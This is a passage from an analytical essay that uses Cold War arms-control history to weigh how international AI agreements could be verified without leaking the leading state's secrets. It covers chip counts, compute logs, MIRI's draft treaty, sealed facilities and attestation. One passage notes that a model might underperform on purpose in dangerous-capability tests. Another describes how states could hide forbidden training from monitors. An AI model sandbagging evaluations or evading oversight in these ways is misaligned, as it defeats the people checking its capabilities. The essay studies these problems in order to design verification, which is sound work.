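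American officials disliked the proposal too, according to records that Coe and Vaynman cite. Checking a ban on new re-entry vehicles, which carry warheads back through the atmosphere, might have revealed how American warheads worked or how they would get past Soviet defences. The officials decided that factory inspections were not in the American interest, but that they could not trust a freeze without them. One of them later said that the idea was "really no more acceptable to the Americans than to the Russians".

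The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks produced the SALT I agreement in 1972. It resembled the freeze, but it relied on satellites instead of inspectors and limited launchers instead of missiles, because a satellite could reliably see a silo or a submarine but not the missile inside. Counting launchers removed the need for access, but it left the number of warheads on each missile unlimited, and both sides kept adding them.

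A similar compromise had already made a partial ban on nuclear tests possible. The two governments could not agree on inspections to tell underground tests from earthquakes, so their 1963 treaty banned tests everywhere except underground.

### The INF treaty and "anytime, anywhere"

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) treaty of 1987 eliminated both sides' land-based intermediate-range missiles and some with shorter ranges. The Soviet Union had more of these missiles, while the United States led in much of the technology that inspectors might see. Satellites alone could not verify the treaty, because the missiles were small and crews could move their launchers at night. In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed "anytime, anywhere" inspections, with almost unlimited access to any site connected with missiles.

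Equal access on those terms would have exposed both sides. Soviet factories made missiles that the treaty would not ban, and inspectors who looked inside would have learned how many there were and how they worked. In the United States, Soviet inspectors might have seen stealth technology, advanced radar and industrial processes. Soviet negotiators refused, believing that the Americans wanted to find weaknesses in Soviet weapons.

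Coe and Vaynman argue that both sides at first thought the trade-off between transparency and security was severe, and that the treaty became possible because they came to see it as mild. Their account involves separate changes in how inspections were done and in Soviet opinion.

American engineers changed the inspection method so that no one had to open a missile's canister. The banned SS-20 missile looked much like the permitted SS-25, and the same factory made both. Their first stages were identical, but their second stages differed in size, so an X-ray scanner at the factory gate could measure the second stage through the canister. The inspectors would know whether a banned missile was leaving and would learn very little about the others. Soviet officials remained wary, and later complained that the scanner's images were a few centimetres larger than the treaty allowed.

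Soviet leaders changed their minds about inspections partly because they decided that their generals were hiding weaknesses rather than military secrets. At a Politburo meeting in August 1986, the chief of the general staff, Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, warned that inspectors of Soviet troops in Europe would find them weak and disorganised and "see all that shame". The politicians outvoted him. The foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, later wrote that resistance to inspections had mostly been an effort to hide weaknesses. Inspections also appealed to Mikhail Gorbachev because they would give him more control over the armed forces and their suppliers.

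Soviet leaders then proposed more intrusive inspections than US officials wanted. In April 1987, Gorbachev offered very intrusive checks to the US secretary of state. His chief negotiator pointed out that the Americans would send inspectors only to the factory gate, while the Soviet side would let them inside. Some of these offers may have been bluffs, but internal papers show that Soviet officials had seriously considered inspections of missile factories.

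The prospect of admitting Soviet inspectors alarmed American officials. As a treaty came closer, newspapers reported an intense argument inside the government. Critics nicknamed "anytime, anywhere" inspections the "Fruit Loops" proposal, because they would have let Soviet inspectors into a breakfast cereal factory. The CIA recommended against any on-site inspections. Maynard Glitman, the chief American negotiator, wrote in his memoirs that trying to be certain about Soviet behaviour meant accepting measures that put American secrets at risk. Less than a month before the treaty was complete, the final arguments were largely about verification, and the Americans were still trying to exclude some of their own sites.

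The treaty let inspectors visit only sites that the two governments had listed, not any site they suspected. The United States could permanently watch the gate of one Soviet factory, at Votkinsk, and the Soviet Union could do the same at a rocket-motor plant in Magna, Utah. Short-notice visits were limited to 20 a year at first. These inspections were still among the most intrusive that the two powers had ever accepted. But Washington had given up the most demanding part of its proposal, the search for undeclared sites, knowing that the Soviet Union could then hide some violations.

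Coe and Vaynman's account fits these events well, though it is hard to separate the effect of the new inspection method from that of the new Soviet leadership. Gorbachev wanted to end an expensive arms race, and a leader who wants a treaty has a motive to decide that inspections are harmless. Much of the evidence about the Soviet debate also comes from memoirs by people on the winning side. The American retreat is better evidence for the realist, because the state with more advanced technology demanded access for years and then objected once its rival was ready to accept.

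### Managed access under the Chemical Weapons Convention

The talks on chemical weapons raised a similar problem. Both superpowers had large stocks, so neither had a clear lead in the weapons themselves. But chemical weapons can be hidden almost anywhere, so inspectors might need to visit sites that held unrelated secrets, and the United States had more advanced technology to protect at those sites.

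In March 1984 American officials disagreed about what to propose. The Office of the Secretary of Defense wanted inspectors to have "unimpeded" access to all military and government-owned sites. The State Department, the Joint Chiefs and the intelligence agencies objected that any country could then get into a secret American facility just by filing a complaint. According to a memorandum that Coe and Vaynman quote, they thought the United States should not propose terms it "cannot itself accept". The draft that Vice President George H. W. Bush presented in Geneva the next month was still very demanding.

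The Soviet Union had long insisted that inspections be voluntary, but in 1987 it accepted mandatory challenge inspections, which any treaty member can request at any site in another member's territory. Within a few years, the United States was asking for weaker rules.

The finished treaty, which countries began signing in January 1993, keeps challenge inspections but limits them through managed access. The host cannot refuse a visit, but it may cover equipment, log off computers and put away papers that have nothing to do with chemical weapons. It can ask inspectors to test samples only for banned chemicals. It can also negotiate how close they get, and has up to 108 hours after they arrive in the country to let them into the site. A host that withholds full access must make every reasonable effort to show in some other way that it is complying.

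Managed access was enough to get the treaty signed, but it did not entirely satisfy the United States. The 1998 US law implementing the treaty allows the president to refuse a challenge inspection on national security grounds, an exception the treaty does not contain. No one knows how well managed access protects secrets in a challenge inspection, because no government requested one in the treaty's first 25 years. The host would have to cover enough to protect its secrets without covering so much that it looked guilty.

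### The Biological Weapons Convention protocol

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention bans germ weapons but has no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly ran an enormous weapons programme in breach of it. The programme's exposure around the end of the Cold War gave the United States an obvious reason to want inspectors in Russian laboratories. Yet the United States opposed stronger monitoring in 1991, mainly to protect its own biodefence programme, according to a history by Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas that Coe and Vaynman quote. Research into protection against germ weapons can require scientists to study the weapons themselves.

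Other countries kept trying, and from 1995 they negotiated a protocol that would have added declarations, visits and investigations. The United States took part in the talks but rejected the draft in July 2001. Its negotiator, Donald Mahley, said the protocol would endanger national security and confidential business information and would not catch cheats.

The United States was well ahead in both biotechnology and biodefence, so this is the clearest case of a leader refusing equal access because it had more to expose. The draft already provided for managed access, which had been enough for chemical weapons. It was not enough for biological weapons, partly because they give inspectors less to find. Making a militarily useful amount of nerve agent takes a sizeable plant and particular chemicals, whereas a germ weapon can begin as a few vials in a laboratory that also makes vaccines. Covering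 up equipment to protect secrets is therefore more likely to hide evidence of a weapon too. Inspections would have had to reveal more to be useful, which is the severe form of Coe and Vaynman's trade-off.

Some of what Washington wanted to hide would not have helped a rival catch up. In September 2001, The New York Times revealed that the CIA had built copies of a Soviet germ bomb and that the Pentagon had assembled a small germ factory from commercial parts, both to study the threat. Some lawyers and arms controllers thought such work came close to breaking the ban on biological weapons. Inspections might therefore have exposed the United States to accusations as well as spying, and outsiders cannot tell which worried officials more.

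### Missile-test data under New START

In the talks on New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, the unequal exposure came from how much each side was testing. A missile on a test flight broadcasts telemetry, which includes measurements such as its acceleration and when its stages separate. The first START treaty, signed in 1991, required each side to share the telemetry from nearly all its tests. When the two governments negotiated a replacement, Russia was developing new missiles, including the submarine-launched Bulava, while the United States was mostly testing an established design. Keeping that rule would have revealed far more about Russia's future forces than about American ones.

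Russia objected to sharing data on its offensive missiles, though the United States was generally the more advanced military power. Vladimir Putin, then prime minister, argued in December 2009 that if the Americans wanted this data, they should share data on their missile defences. That would have offset what Russia revealed with information from a field where the United States was ahead, but the United States did not agree.

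The treaty instead requires an exchange "on a parity basis". Under its protocol, each side shares telemetry from an equal number of launches, up to five a year, and chooses which of its own launches to include. In an invented example, Russia conducts ten launches in a year, six of them with a new missile, and the United States conducts four with an old one. Sharing everything would give the Americans ten sets of data and the Russians four. Under the treaty, each side shares at most four, and Russia can choose the four launches of its older missiles.

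New START's quota on telemetry sharing was easy to accept partly because verification no longer depended on that data. START I had limited how much weight missiles could carry, and telemetry helped to check this, but New START had no such limit. If checking the treaty's limits had required data from every test, a side could have hidden a violation by withholding the most revealing tests.

The arrangement lasted until 2023, when Russia suspended its participation in New START during the war in Ukraine and the United States stopped sending telemetry in response. The treaty expired in February 2026. The quota ended because relations broke down, not because one side had learned too much from it.

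### The pattern

The table sets the cases side by side, with SALT I as a seventh.

| Case | Who was ahead | What equal access would have exposed | Who objected | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic energy, 1946 | United States | American bomb know-how, Soviet territory | American officials to early disclosure, the Soviet Union to the whole plan | No agreement |
| Open Skies, 1955 | United States | Soviet bases and weaknesses | Soviet Union | No agreement, then spy planes |
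| Freeze to SALT I, 1964–72 | United States at first | American warhead details, Soviet bases | Both, the Americans in private | Limits that satellites could check |
| INF, 1980–87 | United States in technology | Stealth and radar, Soviet missile designs | Soviet Union, then American agencies | Listed sites and one factory gate each |
| Chemical weapons, 1984–93 | United States in most military technology | Secrets at unrelated sites | Soviet Union, then the United States | Managed access |
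| Biological weapons protocol, 1995–2001 | United States | Biodefence and company secrets | United States | No agreement |
| New START, 2009–10 | United States in most technology, Russia in new missile tests | New Russian missiles | Russia | Equal quota |

The technological leader objected at some point in five of the seven cases, so the fear the realist describes is real. But only the biological weapons protocol failed mainly for that reason. In 1946 and 1955 the Soviet Union refused, and it was the more secretive state and behind in technology. While Moscow refused, Washington could demand access without thinking hard about what it would have to reveal in return, and its objections grew once Moscow began to agree. The record may therefore understate how much leading states dislike equal inspection, because so few lagging states have agreed to it.

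No successful remedy gave the leader special terms. In the INF treaty, the chemical weapons treaty and New START, both sides kept equal rights and agreed to reveal less. The Baruch plan, by contrast, would have let the United States keep its advantage while the Soviet Union opened up in stages. If Beijing rejected such terms as Moscow did, an AI agreement that favoured the United States would fail even though it resolved the realist's objection.

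The effect of the remedies is harder to judge. Three of the four treaties came after Gorbachev took power, when both governments wanted agreements more than before, and the biological protocol failed even in this more favorable period, despite managed access. The remedies probably allow governments that already want a deal to make one.

In the successful cases, the secrets at risk were also mostly separate from what inspectors needed to verify, which may not be true of AI. An inspector could check the size of a missile stage without learning anything about stealth aircraft. In the atomic and biological cases, the sensitive knowledge was about the technology the agreement would have controlled, and neither negotiation succeeded. An AI agreement that required inspectors to examine training methods would have the same difficulty, while one that limited the number of chips would be more like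 SALT I.

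## The reply that inspectors need to see very little

One reply to the realist is that AI inspectors could work much as American inspectors did at the gate of the Votkinsk missile factory, where they could measure rocket stages through closed canisters but learn very little else. On this view, the leader does have more know-how to expose, and the follower could use it, but equal access doesn't have to expose it. If each side's inspectors are allowed to establish only a few facts, and those facts reveal little about how to build better AI, the leader keeps its secrets even though both sides have the same rights.

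The reply then depends on the verification target, the specific fact that inspectors have to establish. A suitable target shows whether the host has kept the rule, and inspectors can confirm it from evidence that reveals little else. Some targets meet this standard much better than others.

### What four targets would reveal

The simplest thing to inspect is the number of chips at a site. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a procedure in which the host declares its chips, inspectors look for a random sample of them, and cameras then monitor the chips so that nobody can move them between visits. The sample can be small. If a host has declared 10,000 chips and secretly removed 500, each chip that inspectors look for has a 95% chance of being there, so 60 checks have a 1 − 0.95^60, or 95%, chance of finding at least one missing.

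While counting chips, inspectors also see the cooling, cabling and guards, and this information is mostly useful for targeting the site. The host can cover cables and screens, lead the inspectors to the chosen racks by a fixed route, and agree in advance on what each camera will cover, but it can't hide how many chips it has or where they are.

Checking the total compute used in a training run takes more evidence, because inspectors need to know what the chips were doing. The host can log every job and show that the chip time not in the log is too little for a forbidden run. The lower the limit, the more complete the log has to be. By one estimate, 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips can perform 10^26 FLOP in about 116 days, enough for roughly three runs of that size a year. If the limit is 10^26 FLOP, the host has to account for about 68% of the chips' time over the year to rule out even one forbidden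 run. If the limit is 10^24 FLOP, the same chips could complete over 300 forbidden runs in a year, and the host has to account for 99.7% of their time.

A log can expose the timing and size of every experiment. The host could give inspectors only daily totals for broad types of work and keep the details sealed unless the totals look wrong. But the totals may look wrong for innocent reasons. Chips often repeat operations during training to save memory, so a developer might honestly report a run of 10^25 FLOP when its chips performed 1.5 × 10^25. The difference of 5 × 10^24 FLOP is five times a limit of 10^24. An inspector can't tell whether the extra computation came from a hidden second run without learning something about how the host trains its models.

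For some rules, inspectors need only to know whether a cluster is training a model or running a finished one. Thousands of chips that train a model together must constantly exchange large amounts of data about changes to its weights. Chips that answer customers' questions can work in much smaller groups, and little more than text has to pass in and out. The host could therefore divide its chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones leading out of it. Inspectors would check the network equipment and install cameras to make sure nobody changed it. They would learn how the host had wired the site but would not need to see any code, and the host could cover everything except the connections.

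The slow connections would also hinder some permitted work, such as generating video, and they might stop working as a safeguard if developers learn to train models with less communication. Inspectors could instead measure how much power the chips draw. But a state could disguise training as ordinary use if it accepted a slowdown of perhaps 20%, so *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests letting inspectors read the code once while they record the normal pattern of power use. After that, they would monitor only the power, and ask to see the code again if the pattern changed. Occasional access is better for the host than permanent access, but it still lets foreigners read the code.

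The hardest of these facts to establish without exposing much else is whether a model passed agreed tests. The inspectors need the result and some assurance that the host tested the model it actually uses. If they can question the model themselves, they learn what it can do, and with enough answers their country could distil it. The host can prevent this by running the tests in a secure facility and releasing only "pass" or "fail". (The inspectors have a secret here too, since a host that saw the questions beforehand could train its model to pass.)

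A bare "pass" is also the least trustworthy result. In a test for dangerous abilities, a developer can make a model perform badly on purpose, and a model might do so on its own. To find out what the model can really do, testers may have to retrain it or examine its internal workings, which requires much more access than asking it questions.

### Chips and researchers in the MIRI draft

In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, that combines narrow targets with very broad ones. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, about a third of what DeepSeek used for its V3 model. Each country would have 120 days to move every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, to a declared site, and would update its register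 of these chips every 90 days. Inspectors would monitor how the chips were used, but sites important to national security could rely more on automatic equipment and admit fewer foreigners. MIRI concedes that treating sites differently might seem unfair.

These rules are mostly about chips, but the draft also covers smaller runs. For any run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the developer would have to show officials all its training code and data, and could not start until on-site American and Chinese inspectors had approved in writing. The inspectors would check that the code used only techniques on an approved list. They could not take any data away, but they could remember what they had read. Secrets might also leak through the list, because a developer with an unpublished method would have to disclose it for approval or stop using it in runs of this size.

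Enforcing the limits on research would bring inspectors closest to know-how. The draft bans work that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. Inspectors can't detect such work by counting chips, since researchers can develop a new method with a whiteboard and a small cluster. American and Chinese officials would therefore interview researchers and track where people who used to work on restricted topics are employed, and they might place auditors in organisations that had previously done AI research. MIRI estimates that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, few enough that tracking many of them is feasible. But an auditor can't judge whether a project is allowed without understanding it, and a rival could gain more from one frank conversation with a senior engineer than from a year of counting chips.

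While the treaty lasted, nobody could lawfully use a leaked method in a large training run, so a leak would hurt the leader most if the treaty collapsed and the follower resumed training with the leader's methods. MIRI lists both the leakage of sensitive information and the loss of the American lead among the drawbacks of its proposal. It accepts them because it believes a race to superintelligence could end in human extinction, which makes the benefit of an agreement (B in the worked example) enormous. A government that did not share this belief would have good reason to accept the rules on chips and reject the rules on research.

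### How much can a thousand answers reveal?

If inspectors may report only the answers to agreed questions, their reports can reveal only a limited amount of information. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, so a thousand such answers carry at most 1,000 bits. The weights of a model with a trillion parameters, stored at 8 bits each, take up 8 trillion bits. However the questions were chosen, the answers could convey at most one part in 8 billion of that file.

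Most answers would carry less than a full bit, because the other side could partly predict them. If a rival is already 90% sure that the answer will be "yes", the average information in the answer is

−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 = 0.47 bits.

This rules out copying the weights through the reports, but it protects training methods much less. At 8 bits a character, 1,000 bits can hold a 125-character sentence, which may be enough to explain the idea behind a new training method. Twenty well-chosen yes-or-no questions can identify one possibility out of a million, since 2^20 is slightly more than a million. An inspector who could ask anything might soon learn the most important choices the leader made in training. Negotiators can prevent this by writing the questions into the treaty.

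Even then, bits are a poor measure of value, because a single answer can reveal that a very large training run succeeded. Suppose the follower is considering a run ten times larger than any it has tried. The run would cost 6 and return 10 if it worked, and the follower thinks it has a 50% chance of working. The expected return of 5 is less than the cost, so the follower does not try. Then an inspector reports that the leader has completed a run of this size and that the model passed its tests. If the follower takes this as proof that its own run would work, it goes ahead and gains 4. Because the follower had a 50% chance of getting this report, the inspection was worth 2 to it in advance, even though the report contains only one bit.

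A treaty could reduce this problem by having inspectors check only whether any run exceeded the limit, and not how well permitted runs went. This would not work if the rule were about the model's abilities.

### Who sees the evidence

The 1,000-bit limit applies to what inspectors report, not to what they see. They may have to read thousands of lines of code to answer one question about a training run, so the leading state has reason to care who the inspectors are.

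One solution is a neutral inspectorate, staffed by people who work for an international body or come from countries outside the rivalry. They would see the evidence and tell the two governments only whether each had complied. The International Atomic Energy Agency is a precedent, since its statute forbids staff to disclose industrial secrets they learn on the job. An AI inspectorate would be harder to staff, because most people who can follow the code of a frontier training run have worked for American or Chinese companies. An agency could train others, but it would need to pay them well and keep their skills current.

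Inspectors might also report secretly to their own governments. Confidentiality rules can deter an inspector who would like to sell a secret, but they are weaker when a government orders its own citizen to pass one on. The risk grows with the number of inspectors. If each has an independent 2% chance of working for a rival, the chance of at least one spy is about 10% in a team of five and 64% in a team of 50. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* mentions inspectors who live at the site and have limited contact with home. The limited contact would delay a spy's reports, but living at the site would give the spy months to learn about it.

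Under the confidentiality clauses in MIRI's draft, inspectors who visit a suspected site must pass on only what is relevant to the agreement. But the clauses also give both the United States and China the right to all of the technical body's information, unfiltered, so the body could lawfully send American secrets to Beijing. MIRI included this right because it expects both governments to insist on doing their own analysis. A government that fears a secret AI programme may not accept a neutral official's assurance that everything is in order, especially if it can't examine the evidence.

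The two sides could instead build a jointly trusted facility, a small group of computers that both have examined and guard. The host would bring its records or its model there, the computers would carry out the agreed check, and only the answer would leave. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists such clusters among what governments still need to build. Few people would see anything, and the facility could do much of the work of a neutral inspectorate without the two sides having to find neutral experts. But each side would have to be sure that the other had not tampered with the equipment. A hidden flaw could be worse for the leader than an inspector who leaks secrets, because a spy with access to the computers could copy a whole model.

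### What narrow inspections miss

The main objection to narrow targets is that they leave more room to cheat. Inspectors who count chips at declared sites learn nothing about undeclared ones. The table shows how long secret sites of different sizes would need to reach the 10^24 FLOP limit and how hard MIRI thinks they would be to find.

| H100s at the secret site | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | How hard it would be to find |
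|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Easy |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Probably fairly easy |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Unclear |
| 100 | 117 days | Possibly quite difficult |
| 16 | 2 years | Harder still |

A cheat would not need many chips. MIRI estimated in 2025 that smugglers had probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. If inspectors missed just 1% of the lower figure, those 1,000 chips could complete a forbidden training run in 12 days. A host could also divide a run among several small sites, which is becoming easier as developers learn to train models across distant data centres.

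To find secret sites, a government needs broader rights, such as visiting places it suspects and interviewing people who may know about them. MIRI's draft gives a country 24 hours to open a suspected site and allows up to 20 such inspections a year in each country. But the executive council, whose first members are the United States and China, has to approve each one unanimously, so either country could veto an inspection of itself. The veto would protect the leader from visits intended only to collect secrets, but a country that was cheating could also use it to avoid being caught.

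Better training methods are another way around a narrow rule, and using them may not break it. If efficiency triples every year, a run of 10^24 FLOP in two years' time will produce a model as good as one that takes 9 × 10^24 today. After a little over four years, the same limit will allow a model that would now take a hundred times as much compute. If efficiency grew 16-fold a year, this would take 20 months. The agreement could lower its limits to keep up, but inspectors would have to find ever smaller clusters. At the slower rate, the largest cluster that could escape monitoring would fall from 16 H100s to about five after one year and fewer than two after two years.

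MIRI favors restricting research as well as chips, partly because a limit on compute stays effective if nobody improves the methods. But enforcing the research rules requires audits and interviews that would expose know-how, so the leader can't have both a lasting limit and narrow inspections unless methods stop improving for some other reason. A reasonable compromise might be a treaty that relies on chips alone and has to be renewed every two or three years, so that the two sides can set new limits before the old ones become useless.

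Narrow inspections make a large difference to the worked example. Suppose they reduce the leader's loss from leakage from 1 to 0.2 and the follower's gain from 4 to 0.8. The leader then gains 9.8 from the agreement and the follower gains 10.8, so

U = 9.8 − k.

The leader refuses only if k is above 9.8, compared with 1.8 under the original inspections.

This assumes that the agreement is still worth 10 to each side when inspectors see less. Suppose the original inspections would catch all cheating, but under the narrow ones there is a chance s that the follower cheats and gets away with it, which costs the leader 5 and gives the follower 5. The leader then refuses when

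k > (9.8 − 5s) / (1 + 10s).

| Chance that the follower cheats successfully | Leader refuses when k exceeds |
|---|---|
| 0% | 9.8 |
| 10% | 4.7 |
| 20% | 2.9 |
| 35% | 1.8 |
| 50% | 1.2 |

With these invented numbers, narrow inspections are better for the leader as long as the chance of successful cheating stays below about 35%. If the leader lost 20 and the follower gained 20 from cheating, because the forbidden model brought a large military advantage, the chance would have to stay below about 9%.

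A high limit on the size of training runs helps keep the chance of undetected cheating low. To break a limit of 10^26 FLOP within four months, a cheating state would need to run about 10,000 H100s in secret, and intelligence agencies could probably find a site of that size. A limit of 10^24 FLOP is much easier to break unnoticed, and a ban on research is easier still. Narrow inspections therefore answer the realist's objection well if the agreement is modest and the two sides update it often, but poorly if it is meant to stop AI progress altogether.

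## The reply that machines can prove compliance without showing secrets

Inspectors can't enforce a rule about training methods or a model's abilities just by counting chips, but if they read the code, they may learn too much. Advocates of technical verification propose having a machine read the code instead. The rival would be told only whether the leader had kept the rule, so the leader could have its most valuable know-how checked without showing it to anyone. Physicists who work on nuclear disarmament have tried to solve a very similar problem.

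### Checking a warhead without seeing inside it

If a treaty requires a country to dismantle some of its warheads, inspectors must check that it doesn't hand over dummies. But the measurements that distinguish a real warhead from a dummy also reveal much about the warhead's design. One solution is an information barrier, a sealed device that measures the object, compares the result with a stored standard and shows the inspectors only a green or red light.

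The weakness of an information barrier is that the secret is still inside the device. The host has to worry that the inspectors have altered it to record the measurement, and the inspectors that the host has made it always show a green light. Glaser, Barak and Goldston argue in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* that information barriers make inspection equipment more complicated and harder to certify, which may reduce confidence in the agreement.

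In *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014), the same three scientists proposed a method that never measures the secret. It is based on the zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic idea from the 1980s. Philippe, Barak and Glaser (2015) describe such a proof as one that reveals nothing beyond the fact that a claim is true.

The inspector starts with a reference warhead that both sides accept as real and checks whether a second object matches it. A beam of neutrons passes through each object and leaves bubbles in an array of detectors behind it. The pattern of bubbles would reveal the design, so the host secretly preloads the detectors with bubbles that form a negative of the expected image. Suppose every detector should end up with 5,000 bubbles and a real warhead would add 1,200 to one of them. The host preloads that detector with 3,800. If the object is real, the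 inspector finds 5,000 bubbles in every detector, which reveals nothing about the design. If it is a dummy that adds 2,000 bubbles to that detector, the inspector finds 5,800 there.

A dishonest host could prepare one array to match the dummy, so the inspector chooses at random which array goes behind which object. The cheating would go undetected half the time in a single round, but only 1 time in 32 over five rounds. Glaser and Goldston (2015) therefore put the inspector's confidence after five rounds at 95%.

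The 2014 results came from calculations. According to Cosmos' *Fake nuclear warheads exposed with neutron imaging*, a team led by Sébastien Philippe later compared physical objects in this way, though not actual warheads.

### An AI version, step by step

Several designs for verifying AI compliance follow roughly the same steps. Suppose an agreement forbids certain training methods, and an American company has to show China that it hasn't used them.

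The company begins by computing a hash of its code, its data and its model. A hash is a short string that a standard formula produces from a file. Changing one character of the file changes the hash, and nobody can feasibly find a different file with the same hash. Handing over the hash therefore commits the company. If it later produces the file, China can recompute the hash and confirm that nobody has altered anything. At this stage China learns how many files the company has committed to and when, but not what they contain. (Short files need extra care. If a setting has only a million possible values, a rival could hash all of them and see which one matches, so the company would add a long random number before hashing.)

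A commitment shows only that a file exists, but attestation can show that a chip ran it. The chip holds a secret key and uses it to sign a report that identifies, by hash, the code it has run. Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips can already do this as part of confidential computing, which also hides the code and data from whoever operates the machine. China would learn which committed program ran on which chips, and probably for how long.

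Network taps are an alternative for chips that can't be relied on to sign anything. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose putting a tap on every wire that carries information into or out of a data centre. The taps would hash all the traffic, and an auditor could later demand the original data behind any hash. Some of the parts already exist. According to Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, manufacturers sell optical cable splitters in volume, and stock-trading networks use very fast taps. Engineers still have unanswered questions about tapping the links between chips inside the data centre. China might learn from the hashes alone how much data crossed the boundary and when, which could show that a company was preparing a release. Sending the hashes at fixed intervals would hide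 most of this.

China picks a random sample of the records only after the company has committed to them, so the company can't prepare honest records just for the sample. The company takes the chosen records to a sealed facility that both sides trust, like the one in the previous section. Computers there check that the records match the hashes, rerun that part of the work and compare the results. On 10,000 H100 chips, a forbidden run of 10^24 FLOP would take up about 0.3% of a year's work. If the records all cover equal amounts of work, a sample of 1,000 has about a 95% chance of including at least one that the company falsified to hide such a run.

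Rerunning AI work does not give exactly the same results, because chips may add long lists of numbers in a different order and round differently. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) introduces a compact fingerprint of a model's intermediate calculations that tolerates these small differences but can still reveal an unauthorised change to the model.

Sampling protects training data better than it protects weights and code. If 1% of the training data enters the facility, a leak there exposes at most 1% of the data. But the computers need the whole model to reproduce even one answer, and they need the relevant training code and the weights from that step to reproduce one step of training. The leader's weights and much of its code therefore have to enter the facility, however small the sample is.

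The computers running the check would output only the verdict, and both sides can read the checking program beforehand to make sure of this. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, considers this a great improvement on human inspectors, who notice things they weren't sent to see and remember them afterwards. After the check, the computers would delete the company's data. China would learn no more from the verdict than from an equally short answer about chips, even though the check was much more thorough.

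The exception is when China keeps its test questions secret, because the company then can't be sure that they are only about compliance. A test supposedly about dangerous abilities might be designed to fail any model with a particular technical feature, and China would learn from the verdict whether the American model had it. Harack and colleagues suggest "meta-evaluations", which check that a hidden test does what its owner claims, but accept that these may never be perfect.

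This scheme is closer to an information barrier than to the zero-knowledge protocol for warheads, because the secrets enter a machine. A true zero-knowledge proof would let the company prove mathematically that a computation followed the rule, without moving its code or weights anywhere. For large models, producing such a proof still takes far more computation than the original work. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* therefore proposes sealed facilities, with zero-knowledge proofs as a later option "if and when they mature".

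### What exists in late 2026

Parts of the scheme already work between organisations on fairly good terms. The non-profit OpenMined, the UK's AISI and Anthropic have shown how several parties can inspect a program together and then run it on private data from more than one of them. Harack, who describes the demonstration, thinks confidential computing is probably good enough for checks on commercial models. But he would not assume it could protect state secrets, because its designers did not build it to withstand a determined effort by the United States or China.

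The working paper *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes six layers of verification, each of which might eventually be enough on its own. One uses security features built into chips, and two use external devices, such as network taps and power meters. The other three rely on whistleblowers, intelligence agencies and interviews with staff. According to the paper, states are likely to be able to get around the chips and devices until researchers make substantial progress, whereas whistleblower programmes and interviews could begin with relatively little preparation. This order is awkward for the leading state, because an engineer can reveal far more know-how in an interview than a chip can in a signed report.

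*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* likewise predicts that most approaches will need years of research. It suggests that physical access to data centres can often make up for missing tools. Such access eases concerns about cheating more than concerns about leaks.

Two companies are building pilot systems. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, is building one that records traffic with network taps on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips and recomputes part of the work. It compares the two runs with DiFR, a method that allows for small differences between them. Lucid Computing, a startup, is attaching monitoring equipment to racks of H100 servers in a research cluster, where a government-funded team tries to defeat it. That team controls the test plan and publishes its results, including negative ones, according to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*.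 Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* says the aim is to find out which combinations of tools survive attack, and at what cost. Both firms have a stake in the field, since governments that adopted these tools would need suppliers. Their descriptions of the pilots cover equipment and plans but give no results.

*Fides*, which presents an open-source software testbed for the same approach, reports that Amodo graded the 17 pieces of engineering the approach requires. Four were active, six had not started and seven were not on track. One difficult piece is proving that a rack's spare memory is empty, so that the host can't use it for hidden work. Amodo's first attempt reportedly took about 24 hours for a single rack and left more than 100 terabytes unwiped.

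In simulations, Fides has about a 46% chance of detecting a device that slips one forbidden training step into a batch of permitted work, and a more than 99.7% chance if the device does this in ten batches. These results are encouraging, but the program generates its own activity records and has never monitored a real chip. Its developers also admit that the part that tells training from other work would not withstand a serious opponent.

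Harack and colleagues think that engineers could design, build and install simple external devices in as little as several months if governments made a focused effort, but that a full system for data centres would take a few years. Checks on training seem further off than checks on the use of finished models. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute*, which discusses the sealed-facility design, suggests starting with the use of models and auditing finished ones until training checks are ready. The leader's know-how is mostly about training, so the leader most needs protection during training checks, for which the tools would be least mature.

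### Whose chips can both sides trust?

Attestation gives the follower its own reason to object. A signed report is only as trustworthy as the chip that signs it, and American companies design most of the world's advanced AI chips. If Washington could obtain the chips' secret keys, or have a hidden flaw built into the chips, American data centres could send false reports and Chinese ones could leak secrets. Even without evidence that Washington had done either, Beijing would have reason to refuse if it had no way to find out.

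At present, the follower would probably have no good reason to trust reports from chips designed in the leading state. Harack and colleagues know of no way to examine the tens of billions of transistors in an advanced chip without destroying it. Nor can anyone prove that two such chips are identical, so taking apart a dozen doesn't guarantee that the next one is safe. An equal right to attestation would therefore favour the state whose companies designed the chips, and the realist argument would become a reason for the follower to refuse. China could use Huawei's chips instead, but the United States would then have the same objection to reports from Chinese data centres.

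The two countries could make trusted chips together, with each watching the other's engineers. Harack and colleagues expect strong resistance, because this could reveal the trade secrets of designers such as Nvidia and manufacturers such as TSMC in Taiwan. The leader might end up worse off, because it would protect training methods that a close follower may soon work out anyway but expose chip technology, in which China is further behind. China would still need the factories and experienced staff to use what it learned, but that would probably not reassure American officials who have spent years restricting chip exports.

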